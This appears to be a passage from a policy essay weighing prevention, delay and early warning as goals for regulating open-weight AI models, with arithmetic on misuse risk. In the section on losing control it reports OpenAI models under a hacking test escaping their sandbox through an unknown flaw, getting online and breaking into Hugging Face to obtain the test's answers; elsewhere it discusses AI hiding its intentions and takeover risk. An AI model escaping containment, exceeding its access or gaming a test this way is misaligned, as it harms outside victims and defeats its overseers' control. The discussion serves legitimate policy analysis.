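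In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a law can't both let anyone publish any open model and prevent catastrophic misuse. That is true of laws that work by controlling models. A law that paid for patching or required DNA screening could reduce the damage from misuse without restricting open weights, though it couldn't guarantee prevention.

The best evidence for the signatories' view of defence is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published eight days before the letter. The company reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems over a weekend, stolen credentials and reached some internal data. To find out what the agent had done, staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which included real attack commands. They first tried leading closed models, but the safeguards blocked their requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator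 from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending stolen passwords or other sensitive data outside the company.

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI (2026), whose models turned out to have carried out the attack, later gave Hugging Face access through its programme for vetted security professionals. If every likely victim had such access beforehand, fewer would be blocked from using hosted models in their defence, though they would still have to send their data to an outside provider.

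The Hugging Face case supports open-weight models in general better than it supports publishing the most capable ones immediately. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier and still good enough for the job. But it was only about four weeks old, so under a mandatory 90-day wait, Hugging Face could not have downloaded it until September and would have had to try an older model. An older model might have worked, since reading logs is easier than building exploits, but the case still shows how a delay can hinder a defender.

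In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Ben Brooks goes further than most of the signatories. He objects to the practice of openly releasing only models that are behind the frontier, because businesses and public agencies would then have to rent the best technology from a handful of companies, which he calls "digital feudalism". By then, developers had already shared over 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which suggests how much people build on open weights. Brooks would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

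Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That is no longer true of hacking. His standard of evidence is also a problem when a release is irreversible, because the evidence may come only after the weights are public. He partly allows for this. Although he firmly opposes delay, he accepts that governments could require outside evaluations before release and have developers share the results with institutes such as CAISI, which would give the government an early "heads up".

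### Waiting for the first serious harm

The blogger Scott Alexander expects that governments will eventually restrict open weights, but he doesn't think people worried about AI should campaign for it now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that the public hates preparing for disasters and loves reacting to them, so anyone who calls for early action uses up goodwill and usually loses. He would save such campaigns for dangers where acting after the first small disaster, or "foreshock", would be too late.

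By this test, action against hacking can wait. Criminals would do billions of dollars of damage, prompting the government to act, long before the internet collapsed. Alexander thinks the same is probably true of biological attacks. On Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups, the median number of deaths is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax attack might then kill two people instead of one, and the government would panic and impose sweeping bans.

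He also gives the best counterargument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there may be no attempts between those two points. If attempts are independent and average *r* a year, the chance of no foreshock in an interval of *t* years is e^(−*rt*). For a one-year interval, that chance is 61 percent with an average of one attempt every two years and 2 percent with four attempts a year. Alexander thinks AI will make attempts more frequent, and that hacking will alarm people anyway. But investigators would also have to discover that the attacker had used AI, which is harder when the model ran on the attacker's own computer.

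The Hugging Face attack is one of Alexander's examples of how people react, but what followed only partly supports him. Two days after OpenAI admitted its role, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, though Mowshowitz points out that it could not reach downloaded weights. In September, after several more attacks by AI agents, President Trump was still defending a hands-off policy (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). By 2 December, House Democrats were planning investigations and new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). So politicians proposed a law within days but were still arguing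 about what to do more than four months later. Alexander could fairly reply that nobody had died and that a worse attack would get a stronger reaction.

A bigger difficulty is that a ban after the foreshock would not recall the model that caused it. Alexander's plan works if that model is only mildly dangerous and the ban stops much more dangerous ones from following. This requires capability to grow in small steps. But GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits jumped suddenly after further training of a base model that was already public. Someone could do the same after a ban, using models downloaded before it.

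### How each goal fails

Prevention fails if even one developer anywhere publishes a dangerous model. Suppose that each developer able to train such a model has a 5 percent chance of publishing it in a given year, and that they decide independently. The table shows the probability that none of them publishes one.

| Developers able to publish | Nobody publishes for 1 year | Nobody publishes for 3 years |
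|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 63% |
| 10 | 60% | 21% |
| 30 | 21% | 1% |

The 5 percent figure is invented, and real developers don't decide independently. Most of the leading ones answer to the Chinese or US government, so an agreement between the two governments could greatly improve the odds of prevention. But the access effect keeps increasing the number of developers who can train a model with the same capability, so the rows further down the table apply over time.

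A competitor's release ends a delay too, but defenders keep whatever they achieved before it. If developers aim for a six-month delay and get four months, maintainers have still had four months to fix software. Prevention that fails after three years also gives defenders three years, but that time helps only if people prepared for failure. A government that expects prevention to work has less reason to pay for that preparation.

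An accurate early warning can still change nothing, as when organisations kept their weak passwords despite the NCSC's 2025 forecast. But a warning doesn't require rival developers to agree, and it is still useful after a competitor releases a model, because a hospital that acts on it is safer whatever Z.ai or Amazon publishes.

### Where prevention still has the better case

Prevention makes most sense for a capability that could cause enormous harm, that society would need many years to defend against, and that only a few developers can produce. Hacking doesn't fit these conditions well, because anyone can already download GLM-5.3, owners can repair most software faster than scientists can develop a vaccine, and developers can't easily separate hacking from ordinary programming.

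The case for prevention is stronger in biology. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, and the strongest defences take years to build. Filtering training data also offers a way to withhold the dangerous capability while still releasing the model, and most users would hardly notice the difference.

Countries may also have enough common interest to reach an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the US cooperated with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of self-preservation. China has encouraged open-weight models so far, but The Wire China suggests that limits may now be necessary.

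It is probably late to prevent the lower levels of biological capability from spreading, given how well gpt-oss and its Chinese rivals already did in 2025. Prevention would have a better chance against models that can substantially speed up research on new biological weapons, if governments agreed on a test before any developer was ready to publish such a model. The agreement would still have to hold as training costs fell, so it would be wise to assume it will eventually fail and use the time before then to work on vaccines and ventilation.

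### Losing control of a model

Toner's argument is about people misusing AI, and she says it doesn't cover the risk of people losing control of the AI itself. Societies have often adapted to criminals' use of new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work in that case.

The Hugging Face attack was a small example of this danger, because nobody at OpenAI had told the models to carry it out. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, with their refusals reduced so that it could measure their full hacking ability. The test environment had no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages, used it to get online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get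 them. OpenAI then deactivated the unreleased model, which would have been impossible if copies of its weights had been public.

But closed weights didn't prevent the attack. The most capable models are the most likely to behave in dangerous new ways, and they exist inside companies months before anyone releases an open-weight equivalent. So for loss of control, oversight of the few leading developers matters most at first. Toner accepts that chip controls may work for a frontier target like this one. The danger from open weights comes later, when anyone can run an equally capable model without supervision. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a single person could deliberately release such an agent with instructions to survive and spread.

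Waiting for a small disaster as a warning is also a worse plan here, because there might not be one. Alexander expects a superintelligent AI to hide its intentions until it could win. He still isn't very worried about open weights in particular. He thinks that if the closed models are well behaved, they will have about six months to help people prepare for a dangerous open one. Their good behavior is a big assumption, since he also says that nobody currently knows how to make AI reliably share human goals.

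Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that open weights could reduce the risk of losing control of AI. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, he also estimates that publishing models which significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. He stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. He bases it on COVID-19's death toll of about 30 million and a yearly chance of a pandemic "somewhat more than 0.1%". Multiplying 30 million by 0.1 percent gives only 30,000 deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 would require a chance of about 0.33 percent.

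Even so, Greenblatt would not campaign against such releases. Outside researchers can study open weights in ways that companies rarely allow with closed models, and open models make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent. If a takeover killed all eight billion people, lowering its probability by 0.00125 percentage points would save 100,000 lives in expectation. Raising it by the same amount would double the expected toll. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure of its direction, so the calculation is a poor basis for accepting so many deaths.

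One reader replied to Greenblatt that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that remains true, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing small models and holding back the large ones. Greenblatt thinks releasing weights will probably be harmful once models can speed up AI research by about 50%, keep copies of themselves running without human help, or greatly accelerate work on biological weapons.

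### Whether the goals get in each other's way

A temporary delay may become permanent. Brooks points to Meta, which in 2025 delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep its future "superintelligence" models closed. The Stimson Center thinks the temporary limits on Mythos Preview may have been right, but fears that less friendly companies will use them as a precedent. An indefinite delay can also turn out to be short. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss indefinitely and published it less than four weeks later.

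Gottheimer's bill protects against endless delay by letting the developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline. But a supporter of prevention could not accept that rule for a model that might help someone start a pandemic. The two goals conflict here because any rule needs a default for when nobody reaches a decision. A government could make release the default for hacking capabilities and continued secrecy the default for the most dangerous biological ones, but it would then have to decide which default applies to a model that has both.

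Promising to release a model later can weaken restraint in the meantime. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models passed independent risk evaluations. The evaluations would be a real safeguard, but companies whose legal protection depended on regular releases would want their models to pass, as would customers waiting for them, and both could put pressure on the evaluators.

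A promised release date can also make waiting easier. A hospital that knows it can download a model in three months has less reason to switch to a competitor's, and competitors have less to gain by rushing out a copy. This works only if people believe the date, so a developer would need to keep to it unless testers found a serious problem.

Some opponents of open weights want to fight early releases mainly to set a precedent for more dangerous models. Greenblatt thinks this is a mistake because it starts a large political fight over a demand that the campaigners only half believe in. Supporters of open weights also take a risk when they oppose every delay. Özcan and colleagues warn that one major misuse could turn the public against all open models, so delaying the riskiest ones by a few months might help keep the rest legal.
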